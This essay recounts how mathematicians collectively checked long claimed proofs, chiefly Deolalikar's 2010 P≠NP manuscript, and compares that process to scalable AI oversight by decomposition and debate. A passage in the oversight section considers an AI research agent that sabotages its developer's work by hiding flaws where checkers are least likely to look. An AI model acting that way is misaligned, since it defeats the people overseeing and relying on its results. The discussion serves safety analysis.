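# Collective human checking of long proofs as a model for overseeing AI

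## Arguments too long for one person to check

A mathematical proof derives a statement from definitions and statements already proved. One competent reader can check most proofs, but some run to several hundred pages or draw on more specialities than any one reader has mastered, so nobody can vouch for the whole. Mathematicians then rely on collective checking, in which many partial experts (people competent to judge only parts of an argument) examine the same proof and share what they find. How well this works matters to AI safety researchers because AI systems increasingly produce work that no single person can evaluate unaided, and several proposals for overseeing these systems also depend on judging the work in parts.

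Two proofs that appeared on November 20, 2026, show how long a mathematical argument can be. Both concern the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement in number theory that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems, which they had found with the help of AI models. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the other proof with the company's model Claude and released it as some 17 million lines of Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians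 Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the argument takes up about 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, acknowledges that arguments may be extremely long or difficult but says that, as a basic value, they should stay open to independent verification. Verifying a 940-page argument already depends on someone having months to spare.

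### What a proof consists of, and how it fails

Definitions fix what the terms in a proof mean. Lemmas are intermediate statements, each with its own proof, that build on one another until the last of them yield the theorem. Suppose a theorem relies on Lemmas 1, 2 and 3, and Lemma 3 relies on Lemma 4. If Lemma 4 is false, the proofs of Lemma 3 and the theorem both fail, even if the other two hundred pages are correct. Lemmas 1 and 2 still hold, and other people can keep using them. An error in a Lemma 5 that the author includes for its own interest but never uses doesn't affect the theorem, and neither does a wrong constant in an estimate if the argument needs only that some constant exists. The damage depends on which later steps rely on the error, and a checker who sees only one page may be unable to tell.

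*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) calculates how quickly the risk of a checking error grows with the length of a proof. If a checker has a one per cent chance of misjudging each step, and the misjudgements are independent, the chance of judging all *n* steps correctly is 0.99 to the power *n*. This is about 37 per cent for a hundred steps, under 14 per cent for two hundred and under 2 per cent for four hundred, and even a short paper can contain hundreds of inferences. Avigad does not conclude that mathematics is unreliable. People obviously do assess many proofs correctly, so the calculation must leave out something that protects them. For one thing, it treats every misjudged step as fatal, whereas most errors in real proofs can be repaired.

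A reader who reports "a problem" in a proof may mean only that a step is unclear, because the author has not written enough for anyone to tell whether it follows. A paragraph of explanation often settles that. A gap is a step that does not follow as written, whether or not someone can repair it. Mathematicians tolerate many gaps. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe ordinary published proofs as full of tacit assumptions and often incomplete or marred by small mistakes. If the conclusion is false, no repair can save the proof. A proof with a fatal gap may still have a true conclusion, but once someone finds the gap, the question is open again.

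In 2010, readers were examining a manuscript by Vinay Deolalikar that claimed to prove P≠NP, the conjecture that for some problems a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but cannot quickly find one. In a comment that the computer scientist Richard Lipton reproduced on his blog in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof* (2010), the mathematician Terence Tao split the question "Is the proof correct?" into three. He asked whether the proof would work after minor changes, whether it would work after major ones, and whether its general strategy could prove any result of this kind. These questions can have different answers and require different evidence. For example, one bad step may invalidate the manuscript as written without ruling out the strategy.

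### Checking the steps and testing the whole

Instead of checking a proof line by line, a checker can ask what else would be true if the argument were sound. In the same post, Lipton describes one such method, the "proves too much" test, in which the checker asks whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false. If it would, the argument is wrong, even if nobody has found a faulty step.

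Lipton's invented example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, which states that all the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, have real part 1/2. The function also has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In the example, Alice proves a lemma that the non-trivial zeros lie symmetrically about the line at 1/2, and uses it to prove the hypothesis. Then she notices that her proof of the lemma never used the fact that the zeros were non-trivial. The same proof would apply to the zero at −2 and put a matching zero at 3, where mathematicians know there is none, so her proof is wrong. However, several commenters corrected the example, pointing out that the lemma is true and that its accepted proof depends on what distinguishes the non-trivial zeros. Alice's proof therefore has a gap that can be repaired. The test correctly showed that her proof was flawed, but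 not whether the lemma was true.

Such tests can take very little effort. Another commenter told of a young professor at Berkeley who called his former adviser, the number theorist Serge Lang, in the middle of the night to announce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lang, who had not read any of the proof, asked which properties of the zeta function it used. When he heard the list, he replied that another function had all of them and did not satisfy the hypothesis, so there had to be a bug. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a related habit to MIT News. P≠NP would imply answers to vastly easier questions that are also open, so Aaronson first checks whether a claimed proof can explain those.

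The test does not locate the error. One reader of Lipton's post objected that a verifier ought to be able to name at least one broken step without referring to a transformed version of the proof. Such a step must exist, but finding it can take much longer than knowing that it exists. Meanwhile, the author can reply that the argument does use the special feature somewhere, and readers must then check the text again. The test and the search for a broken step therefore work best together, and in 2010 readers used both. In *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong*, Aaronson gives two independent reasons for rejecting the manuscript: its general approach could not distinguish hard problems from much easier ones, and the logician Neil Immerman had found critical flaws in one particular part.

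### Two accounts of why proofs deserve trust

On what philosophers call the standard view, a proof is trustworthy because every step could in principle be checked mechanically. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's definition of a rigorous proof as one that someone has written out, or could write out, as a sequence of inferences from the standard axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. Hamami objects that this sets the standard too high, since the proofs mathematicians write look very different. Avigad defends a version of the standard view. When a reader asks why a claim follows, the author answers with smaller steps, which the reader may question in turn. If the proof is correct and the author capable, the questioning ends at inferences that everybody accepts. Few people ever go into that much detail, but people have now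 used proof assistants to do so for substantial theorems, including the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of equal spheres. Avigad reports that people who start such a project do not doubt that a correct theorem can be formalized (rewritten in the proof assistant's language).

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argue that trust in a proof comes from how other mathematicians receive and use it. In their account, a proof is first of all a message. A mathematician explains it to a colleague at a blackboard, and if the colleague is unimpressed, the wise mathematician thinks again. A draft circulates, then referees read it, then a wider public. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, generalize it, find other proofs, and use it as a lemma in their own work. If none of this leads to a contradiction, confidence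 grows. Other mathematicians find the errors, with little help from formal logic. Full formal derivations were in any case out of reach at the time. The paper cites an estimate that deriving one of Ramanujan's conjectures would take about two thousand pages, even taking set theory and elementary analysis for granted.

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues against program verification, the attempt to prove by formal logic that software does what its specification requires. It claims that such verifications are long, shallow and unreadable, so no community will ever read, reuse or refine them, and nobody will have good reason to believe them. People still disagree about the paper. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard planned to reprint it in a collection of classic papers, a colleague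 of Lewis's complained that it was a polemical overreach.

Part of the argument no longer holds. De Millo and colleagues held that one could believe an unreadable verification only as an act of faith. Yet, as Landymore reports, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in Alpöge's proof the day after its release, when no human understood it, and they had good grounds. De Toffoli and Duede disagree, defining a proof as something shareable and intelligible that gives people insight. It is reasonable to want that from mathematics, but it does not bear on whether the theorem is true. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take up a more useful point from the 1979 paper, which is that the requirement for a program is informal while the program is formal, so the step from one to the other must be informal. The same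 applies to theorems. Readers have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the theorem in ordinary language (its statement fidelity).

The two accounts conflict less than their defenders suggest. De Millo and colleagues concede that when mathematicians accept a theorem, they take it to be true in the classical sense, meaning that formal logic could demonstrate it. The standard view therefore defines correctness, while the social account explains how people come to believe that a formal derivation exists when they cannot inspect one. The examples De Millo and colleagues give show that this social process works unevenly. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and searched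 hard for each other's mistake, but neither group found one. The dispute shifted in the Americans' favour only when a third proof agreed with their result.

Lipton later watched the process himself when his blog became a main meeting place for readers of Deolalikar's manuscript. After about a day, Lipton and Regan (2010) noted in *Issues In The Proof That P≠NP* that nobody had yet studied the 102 pages in full depth. But together, readers had raised four main objections, and more than one person had arrived at each.

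### From proofs to the oversight of AI

Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge AI work they could not evaluate unaided. Developers need such methods in training, where they reward a model for good answers and so have to know which answers are good. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts laws or contracts. A misplaced comma in such a document has cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage matters, but paying experts to read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive.

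Decomposition means splitting a question or argument into parts small enough to judge separately. Suppose a client wants to know whether a 300-page contract could ever oblige them to pay more than a million dollars. A different reader takes each clause and notes any sum it makes payable. A final reader sees only the notes and adds up the sums, so nobody reads the whole contract. The method works if the notes include everything that matters. They would miss something if, for example, clause 2 defined "costs" so broadly that clause 190 covered far more than its reader supposed.

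In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, each pointing out the other's errors. With the same contract, the first system might assert that the client's liability stays below a million. The second answers that clause 190, read with the definition in clause 2, has no limit. The first replies that clause 240 caps it, and the judge only has to decide whether it does. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes this as zooming in on one branch of the problem at a time, with people ruling only on the last sub-problem. Theorems show that, under suitable assumptions, a few such rulings can settle a very long computation. Debate fails if the opponent cannot find the flaw, as with an obfuscated argument, a long argument known to be wrong whose faulty step neither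 side can locate.

The 2010 blog discussion was fairly similar. Readers took the parts they understood, as in decomposition, and objectors pressed the author on particular points, as in debate. In both settings, a clearly located flaw is strong evidence against the argument, but a lack of reported flaws is evidence for it only to the extent that the search was likely to find them. That depends on the miss probability, the chance that every checker overlooks a given flaw. If ten readers each have an independent, even chance of overlooking a flaw, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand times. If all ten lack the one speciality needed to find it, ten readers are no more likely to catch it than one.

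The analogy calls for caution, partly because mathematicians chose their own tasks. A specialist in random structures went to the pages on random structures, and nobody had to plan who would read what. An oversight scheme must assign the parts, and a bad division can keep a flaw away from the only person who would recognize it. Famous problems also attract volunteers, which other problems may not. Kallel and El Louadi point out that if a field has *H* expert hours for auditing formal statements and each audit takes *a* hours, it can audit only *H/a* claims, however many the machines produce. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, mentions AI-generated proofs that were submitted to a public database of problems and that no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for.

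The crowd was also unusually strong. According to Science News' *Crowdsourcing peer review*, it included Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields Medalists, who were at least the author's equals in the subject. Scalable oversight is for cases where the judges are weaker than the system they judge. Debate tries to compensate by having an equally capable opponent search for flaws, but dividing a proof among human readers provides no such opponent.

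The difference that seems most serious to us concerns the author.

Honest authors help their checkers even when their proofs are wrong. Deolalikar, a recognized and published scientist, answered questions and revised the paper, and Lipton (2011), in *Deolalikar's Claim One Year Later*, called intellectual honesty the gold standard of the field. Tao observes that human writers tend to leave traces where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down, whereas heavily polished AI text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Buhl and colleagues have to plan for an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work by producing false results. Such an agent could put the flaw where readers are least likely to look, so the success rates of crowds checking honest authors probably overstate how well the same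 crowds would do against it.

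## The 2010 P≠NP manuscript: how a crowd found three flaws in about a week

On Friday, August 6, 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs emailed a 102-page manuscript to a small group of researchers and asked for comments. Science News reports that within hours Stephen Cook, who first formulated the P versus NP question, called the manuscript a relatively serious claim to have answered it. Deolalikar wanted to keep the draft private, but someone leaked it, and the blogger Greg Baker posted it on Saturday. Lipton and Regan (2013) give an insiders' account in *The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd*; Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, was helping Lipton with his blog. A week after the leak, readers had found the three flaws that invalidated the proof.

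### What the manuscript set out to prove

P is the class of problems an algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so multiplication is in P. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding a route that visits *n* cities within a given mileage may take about 2ⁿ steps, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the miles.

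Deolalikar worked with *k*-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set so that all its clauses are true. Each variable is either 0 (false) or 1 (true), and each clause joins *k* variables or their negations with "or". Fast algorithms exist for 2-SAT, but nobody knows one for *k* = 3 or more. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

XORSAT looks almost the same but joins the variables with "exclusive or", which is true when an odd number of its parts are true. Each clause is then a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves such equations quickly, so XORSAT is in P.

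Physicists and mathematicians had studied what happens to the solutions of a random *k*-SAT formula as it gains clauses. For large *k*, the solutions break up into exponentially many clusters before they disappear, and moving from one cluster to another means changing a sizeable fraction of the variables. Deolalikar wanted to show that no polynomial-time algorithm could handle a set of solutions this intricate.

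For that he needed a description of everything such algorithms can do, and he took it from finite model theory, the logic of finite structures. In the 1980s, Neil Immerman and Moshe Vardi had proved that if the elements of a structure come in a fixed order, the problems in P are exactly those expressible in first-order logic with a "least fixed point" operator. First-order statements are about individual elements, such as "for every *x* there is a *y*". The operator applies a rule repeatedly until it adds nothing new. For example, if a formula can mention only which element comes directly after which, the operator can build the complete order from the rule "if *a* comes before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* comes before *c*". The rule reaches twice as far with each round, so this takes about log *n* rounds for *n* elements.

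On the Sunday evening, Regan summarised the proof's strategy in a comment on the blog's first post about it, Lipton (2010), in *A Proof That P Is Not Equal To NP?*. In simplified form, the steps were:

1. Express *k*-SAT as a question in a particular vocabulary, meaning a fixed list of relations that formulas may mention.
2. Fixed-point formulas in this vocabulary express every polynomial-time question about it.
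3. If P = NP, one of these formulas therefore expresses *k*-SAT.
4. That formula yields a polynomial-time algorithm of a particular kind.
5. Such an algorithm contradicts known statistical properties of random *k*-SAT when *k* is at least 9.

### A comment that nobody answered

Regan had been reading for about forty minutes when he began to doubt the third step. He explained why with an analogy based on an idea he had in 1990. Alice holds a string of *n* bits. Bob has to answer a question about it, but he may only name a string and ask whether it equals hers. If Bob can guess, as the idealised machines that define NP can, this restriction doesn't hinder him, because he can guess Alice's string, confirm it with one query and carry on. Without guessing, he has time to try only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ candidates. Limiting Bob's vocabulary to these queries therefore leaves NP as large as before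 but shrinks P. If Deolalikar's vocabulary had a similar effect, he would be separating *k*-SAT from something smaller than P, which would not settle whether P equals NP.

This turned out to be close to the truth, and Regan had posted it within a day or so of the leak, but nobody replied. Two other comments had appeared while he was fixing his symbols, and the replies to those pushed his far down the page. By mid-morning on Monday there were 13 new top-level comments, and the blog's hosting service projected 30,000 readers in 24 hours, about fifteen times the usual number. The six posts from August 8 to August 15 each drew between 129 and 336 comments.

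Readers lose track of earlier comments in threads of that size. On Monday, one reader objected that Deolalikar considered only algorithms that build solutions, whereas a fast algorithm might decide whether a formula has a solution without finding one. Another reader answered that the difference does not matter, because anyone who can decide quickly can also find a solution quickly, by fixing the variables one at a time and checking after each whether the formula still has a solution. On Wednesday, someone in a different thread announced the same objection as a bug in the proof, and someone else had to give the same answer.

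Lipton and Regan therefore spent much of Monday sorting the comments. That evening they published the four main objections, linked to the people who had raised them, and included Regan's doubt about the logic. Overnight, Terence Tao, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Gil Kalai emailed Lipton and Regan, copying in Timothy Gowers, to propose a wiki like those used for the Polymath projects, the open mathematical collaborations Gowers had started in 2009. The Polymath wiki dates the page's launch to August 10. From then on, Regan mostly read the threads, answered queries and checked that the discussions kept up with one another.

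The summaries were incomplete too. When Immerman's letter about the logic appeared on Thursday, Regan said that one of its points seemed new, because he had not found it on the wiki or in the comments he had searched. Anuj Dawar, a British specialist in finite model theory, replied that he had made that point in a comment on the blog the day before.

### Immerman: the logic covered less than P

Deolalikar's argument depended on locality, the property that a first-order formula can tell elements apart only by their surroundings. Two elements are neighbours if some relation connects them. If the vocabulary includes a complete order, every element is a neighbour of every other, and locality is no longer useful. Deolalikar therefore kept only the successor relation, which connects each element to the next. Immerman agreed that fixed-point logic with successor still expresses everything in P.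 In his letter, which Lipton (2010) published in full in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, he objected to two other assumptions.

Deolalikar had reasoned that because the order of a formula's variables does not affect whether it has a solution, the order would play no part in any round of the computation. Immerman replied that the order is irrelevant to the final answer but not to the rounds that lead to it. Building the order from the successor relation is itself a fixed-point computation, and all its rounds contain information about the order.

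The other assumption was that each round adds only single elements to a set, although the rule that builds the order adds pairs. To get round this, Deolalikar treated each pair, or longer tuple, as a single element of a larger structure. That works if the larger structure has relations connecting each tuple to its members, but those relations bring all the elements close together again, so locality is lost. Deolalikar had left the relations out, and Immerman wrote that the logic that remained does not express all of P. Dawar added that the logic, restricted in both ways, cannot even express parity (whether the number of elements is odd or even), which a computer can decide by counting.

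Other readers had seen much of this earlier. On Monday a commenter on Aaronson's blog had described the problem with tuples, but the objection seemed so obvious to him that he thought he was probably misunderstanding something. On Wednesday Albert Atserias, who knew the logic, traced the problem to a single remark in the manuscript. Steven Lindell had posted a similar critique on the wiki. Venkatasubramanian took the agreement of three specialists as independent confirmation, but it was not entirely independent, because Atserias had cited earlier comments. Partial experts raised the problem within about two days, but only Immerman's letter persuaded most readers that it was fatal. Lipton and Regan (2010) remarked in *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* that the proof relied on Immerman's own theorem, so nobody was better placed to say that the theorem did not apply.

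### Williams: the argument would make easy problems hard

Meanwhile, other readers applied the "proves too much" test. Shortly after midnight on the first Sunday night, Cristopher Moore of the University of New Mexico pointed out that the solutions of random XORSAT formulas also form clusters. If clusters made a problem hard, XORSAT would be hard, but it is in P. Moore could not follow the manuscript's remark on this. Aaronson wrote in *The ethics of scientific betting* that someone who had really proved P≠NP should be able to explain immediately why the proof fails for XORSAT.

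Deolalikar's answer appeared on Wednesday, in the post where Lipton described the test. Deolalikar said that 2-SAT never reaches the clustered phase, and that XORSAT reaches it but has linear equations that describe its solutions briefly. He said that *k*-SAT, from *k* = 9 upwards, has the clusters but no such equations, so describing its solutions takes too many parameters. A commenter objected that this was circular. People can describe XORSAT's solutions briefly because they know how to solve linear equations. If *k*-SAT had an equally brief but undiscovered description, it would still count as hard by Deolalikar's reasoning. He needed to prove that no such description exists, which is a large part of proving P≠NP.

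Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist then at IBM, made the most damaging argument against the proof. His first attempt, on Twitter, used a known method for converting formulas into ones with at most one solution. Finding that solution is still hard, so a simple set of solutions does not make a problem easy. A commenter called "harrison" replied that Deolalikar needed only the converse, that a complicated set of solutions makes a problem hard. Williams agreed that his objection did not point to any broken step, and his next argument attacked the claim Deolalikar needed.

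It works by flipping signs. Take the formula (*x* or *y* or *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*) and (*x* or not *y* or not *z*). Each clause rules out one of the eight possible assignments, namely 000, 110 and 011, which leaves five solutions. Choose one of them, say 101. In this solution *x* and *z* are 1, so replace *x* by "not *x*" and *z* by "not *z*" throughout the formula, and the other way round where they already carry a "not". The new formula is (not *x* or *y* or not *z*) and (*x* or not *y* or not *z*) and (not *x* or not *y* or *z*). Its solutions are those of the old formula with the first and third digits switched:

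| Solution of the original formula | Matching solution of the new formula |
|---|---|
| 101 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 111 | 010 |
| 010 | 111 |

The two sets have the same shape. For example, 100 and 010 differ in two places, and so do their partners 001 and 111. However large the formula, the flip preserves the number of solutions and every distance between them, and therefore every cluster. It also makes 000 a solution. The same can be done to any formula that has a solution, and checking whether all zeros satisfy the new formula takes a single pass. Complicated clusters therefore aren't enough to make a problem hard, because this trivial problem can have them too.

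Some readers objected that one must already know a solution to decide which signs to flip. Williams replied in the comments on *An Update On Vinay Deolalikar's "Proof"* (Lipton, 2010) that the conversion need not be fast. It only has to show that easy problems can have solution sets as complicated as those of *k*-SAT. He also gave a version that reorders the variables instead of flipping signs, so that all the zeros in the chosen solution come before all the ones. For example, 101 becomes 011. With *n* variables there are only *n* + 1 such patterns, and a computer can try them all. This version also preserves the number of ones in each solution, so counting them would not rescue the proof.

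Deolalikar's manuscript dealt with a slightly different problem, in which some variables already have values and the question is whether one can complete the assignment. Lipton and Regan adapted the argument by flipping only the unassigned variables. They acknowledged some doubt about this version, because Deolalikar reasoned about probability distributions over solutions as well as the solutions' positions, but they thought the argument could be modified to account for this.

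These objections counted against the proof before readers had agreed on any faulty step. On Wednesday, the day before Immerman's letter, Tao judged that the proof would not survive with minor changes and probably not with major ones, unless someone added substantial new ideas. He was considering all the problems on the wiki, including the early doubts about the logic. Aaronson put more weight on XORSAT. On Monday, before studying the proof in detail, he had offered $200,000 of his own money in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t* if the proof won the million-dollar Clay prize. In an update to that post, he wrote that the proof was "toast" without a convincing answer on 2-SAT and XORSAT. An objection like this would be harder to use in a debate, where a critic normally has to point to a bad step.

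### Tao: a key property was undefined

The manuscript's central quantity was the number of parameters needed to describe a distribution over solutions. An arbitrary distribution over *n* variables needs about 2ⁿ parameters, one probability for each assignment, but far fewer are enough if each variable depends on only a few others. Deolalikar claimed that polynomial-time algorithms produce only distributions that need at most about 2 to the power (log *n*)ᵏ parameters, for some fixed *k*, and that the distribution over solutions to random 9-SAT needs many more.

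On Tuesday night "harrison" asked where the manuscript defined this measure. The next morning Urquhart (2010), in *P NP buzz*, told a mailing list for logicians that at least three-quarters of the text was general remarks or known material, and that the key section lacked both a clear definition of its central model and a proof of its crucial proposition. On Friday an anonymous commenter called "vloodin" asked someone who worked on the statistical physics of these problems whether "number of parameters" was a standard term there. The reply said that people in the field never spoke of it, and that its writer had no idea what Deolalikar meant. Logicians and physicists could easily have assumed that the other field had a definition.

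Tao isolated the problem on Saturday, August 14. The claim about short descriptions can mean two things, which he labelled "pp" and "ppp". A distribution is pp (polylog parameterizable) if it has a short description in terms of its own variables. It is ppp if it is a projection of a pp distribution, meaning that one can add auxiliary variables, describe the enlarged system briefly, and then ignore the added variables.

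Coin tosses show the difference. Suppose we toss *n* coins, write down the results, and add a final bit that records whether the number of heads is odd. This bit depends on all *n* tosses, so someone who has seen all but one of them still has no idea what it is, and a table that gives its value for every sequence of tosses has 2ⁿ rows. Now suppose we also keep a running record, noting after each toss whether the number of heads so far is odd. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the latest toss, so *n* tables of at most four rows describe everything. If we erase the running record, we lose this short description, and the distribution of the tosses and the final bit is ppp but not pp.

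*Projections Can Be Tricky* (Lipton and Regan, 2010) restates Deolalikar's proof as two claims. The first is that if P = NP, the solutions of a *k*-SAT formula have a distribution that is a projection of a "nice" one. The second is that *k*-SAT does not have a nice distribution in the hard phase. Both claims can be true, since a projection of something nice need not be nice, so they don't give Deolalikar the contradiction he needed. Regan compares this to a six-faced solid that casts an eight-sided shadow. The mathematician Henri Lebesgue once made a similar mistake about projections of sets.

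Tao found no sign in the manuscript that Deolalikar was aware of the distinction. The decisive passage, on pages 99 and 100, referred to "the variables" without specifying whether these were the original ones or those of a larger problem. Tao thought that if Deolalikar had written down a precise definition, he would probably have found the flaw himself before sending out the draft.

### How one finding led to the next

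The objections were closely connected. On Friday, after reading Immerman's letter, a commenter wondered whether Deolalikar's restricted logic might be too weak to carry out Gaussian elimination. Dawar had already pointed out that the logic cannot express XORSAT. This partly explains why the argument seemed to make XORSAT hard, since the algorithms this logic describes are too weak to solve it. The same day, Tao wrote that the trouble seemed to start in the logic and show up indirectly in the statistics.

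Deolalikar then retreated on the logic, writing in a footnote to a three-page synopsis that he had realised locality was not the property he needed and that a simpler argument would replace it. Tao found it suspicious that an author could so conveniently discard a component he had presented as important. The retreat also led readers to re-examine the overall argument and ask what property was supposed to separate P from *k*-SAT. While considering that question, Tao found the confusion about projection.

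"vloodin" then used that distinction to argue that the logic could be repaired. A short direct argument, with no finite model theory, shows that anything a polynomial-time algorithm can sample is ppp. XORSAT is also ppp, so it no longer poses a problem for the proof. But Deolalikar would then have to prove that *k*-SAT is not ppp, which means showing that no small circuit can sample its solutions, and that runs into the same known obstacles as P≠NP itself. Regan called it a choice of poisons. Depending on how it is read, the proof either concerns a class smaller than P or confuses pp with ppp. Counting three independent errors would therefore overstate both what was wrong with the manuscript and how many separate things the crowd had to notice.

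Lipton and Regan nearly missed the importance of Tao's discovery. Their summary on August 15 listed two main issues and treated it as a detail of one of them. In the first comment, "vloodin" wrote that it was the central problem and the only flaw that could not be repaired. Tao agreed, but noted that he could say so only with hindsight.

### Was it worth the experts' time?

Russell Impagliazzo, a prominent complexity theorist, wrote early on Wednesday that it distressed him to see so many people spending so much time on the manuscript (comments on Lipton, 2010, *Update on Deolalikar's Proof that P≠NP*). He could find no series of lemmas that implied the theorem. Two or three other claimed solutions had appeared online that month, and he thought this one stood out mainly because people had labelled it "serious". He also complained that vague writing shifts the work from author to reader, because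 readers debate what a passage might mean and reject it only once every possible reading has failed.

An anonymous "Concerned Citizen" went further and called the community's supportive response the biggest mistake of all. The critic said Deolalikar should have written ten pages of plain mathematics and sent them quietly to a few experts, and warned that public encouragement would bring the same commotion every week. Lipton and Regan decided not to answer because they didn't want an argument about manners to crowd out the technical discussion just below it.

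Tao replied that pooling the work had probably saved time overall, although doing it in public made the effort more visible. Without a central discussion, dozens of experts would have heard rumours and each spent hours privately on the same groundwork. He added that the experience would help people filter the next such claim.

The two sides were comparing the discussion with different alternatives. Tao's argument is convincing given that, after the leak and Cook's endorsement, many experts were going to look at the manuscript anyway. Impagliazzo was addressing an earlier question, whether a paper written like this one deserved experts' attention at all, and he seems right that the author should have done more first. Nobody measured the hours experts spent, but Science News reports that a dozen or so top researchers dropped their other projects for a week, which comes to about twelve weeks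 of expert time.

The sceptics noticed one problem sooner than the enthusiasts did. "Concerned Citizen" returned on Friday to say that the failure had been obvious from the start, because the manuscript never formally stated what property all polynomial-time algorithms were supposed to share. Tao's discovery a day later concerned the same omission. But a general complaint about rigour gave other readers little to check. Atserias agreed with Impagliazzo and, in the same comment, named the unjustified step, which others could check.

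The manuscript drew unusual attention, which also limits what one can learn from the episode. *The P-versus-NP page* catalogues many other claimed solutions, and most such claims never attract a crowd. Deolalikar's did because he had a research record, an eminent colleague had endorsed him and the problem is famous. His proof was also wrong, and many experts expected it to be, so the episode cannot show whether such a crowd would recognise a correct proof or how often it would miss a subtle error. Regan writes that readers found what still seem to be all the major issues, but that is the readers' own assessment, and there is no independent list of the flaws to check it against. Claimed proofs that P≠NP are also unusually easy to test, because a checker can see whether the same argument would wrongly show that easy problems such as 2-SAT and XORSAT, which closely resemble hard ones, are hard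 too. For many theorems, there is no similar false statement on which to test the argument.

### What became of the claim

Deolalikar answered the question about 2-SAT but never addressed Immerman's central point that the proof's logic described a class smaller than P. He replied to most objections by saying that the next version would deal with them, and Aaronson told MIT News' *3 questions* that this made the proof "kind of a moving target". Lipton had suggested on August 10 that Deolalikar first use his method to prove something weaker, such as a known result about a very limited kind of circuit, but Deolalikar did not do so publicly. In the days after August 15 he removed his drafts from the web, leaving only the synopsis, and he later announced that he had fixed every issue and sent a revised manuscript to a journal.

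By 2013 Deolalikar's revision had grown to about 200 pages, apparently without much new content, and he had not withdrawn the claim. Lipton and Regan were by then handling a claimed proof of the opposite result, P = NP, slowly and in private. The people involved agreed that this paper needed a clear sequence of lemmas and theorems, careful notation and a length well under 100 pages.

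## Other proofs refuted within days or weeks

Unlike Deolalikar, who never conceded that his proof had failed, four other mathematicians who claimed famous results admitted their errors, two of them within a week. They had stated their arguments precisely enough for one or two specialists to find the step that failed, so refuting these proofs depended less on a crowd.

### Xian-Jin Li and the Riemann hypothesis

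On July 1, 2008, Xian-Jin Li of Brigham Young University posted *A proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Li, 2008), a paper of at least 31 pages. He was a specialist. He had earlier co-written counterexamples to his doctoral supervisor's approach to the problem (Elwes, 2008, *Riemann Hypothesis*).

Terence Tao objected to Li's proof of the Riemann hypothesis about thirty hours after Li posted it, going by the times given in *Proof of Riemann Hypothesis* (Appell, 2008). He objected that an equation on page 20 could hold only if a function carrying information about the primes had a strong symmetry under rescaling, which it does not have. Li posted a revised version the same evening.

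*Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (Woit, 2008) reproduces a different objection from Alain Connes, whose approach Li was following. Li worked with adeles, which are infinite lists that contain one real number and, for each prime *p*, one entry from a number system built around divisibility by *p*. Ideles are the adeles one can divide by, and only finitely many of an idele's entries may be divisible by their own prime. Li took a function defined on the ideles, set it to zero on all other adeles, and applied a Fourier transform, which integrates over all the adeles. Connes replied that the ideles have measure zero among the adeles, which means they contribute nothing to the integral.

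A calculation shows why. A random entry for 2 has a 1/2 chance of not being divisible by 2, one for 3 has a 2/3 chance of not being divisible by 3, and so on. The chance that no entry is divisible by its prime is about 23 per cent for the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, about 12 per cent for the primes below 100, and zero for all primes. The chance for all primes is still zero if finitely many exceptions are allowed.

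Li withdrew the paper on July 6, citing a mistake on page 29, where the theorem Connes had objected to begins. A mathematician from another field had written on Woit's blog that the proof might be "the real deal", having found only a misspelling of Dedekind's name and some lapses in English. More readers from outside the field would not have helped. Woit had noticed that Li thanked five people for finding him jobs but no expert for advice on the proof.

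### Edward Nelson and the consistency of arithmetic

In September 2011 Edward Nelson of Princeton announced that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, was inconsistent. If so, one could prove any statement from them, including 0 = 1. He had posted a short outline of the proof and the unfinished book that was to contain it. Baez (2011), in *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic*, drew attention to the claim on September 27 and within two hours added an objection that Tao had made on Google+. Tao thought the outline too sketchy to count as a proof but could reconstruct enough of it to see where the error would be.

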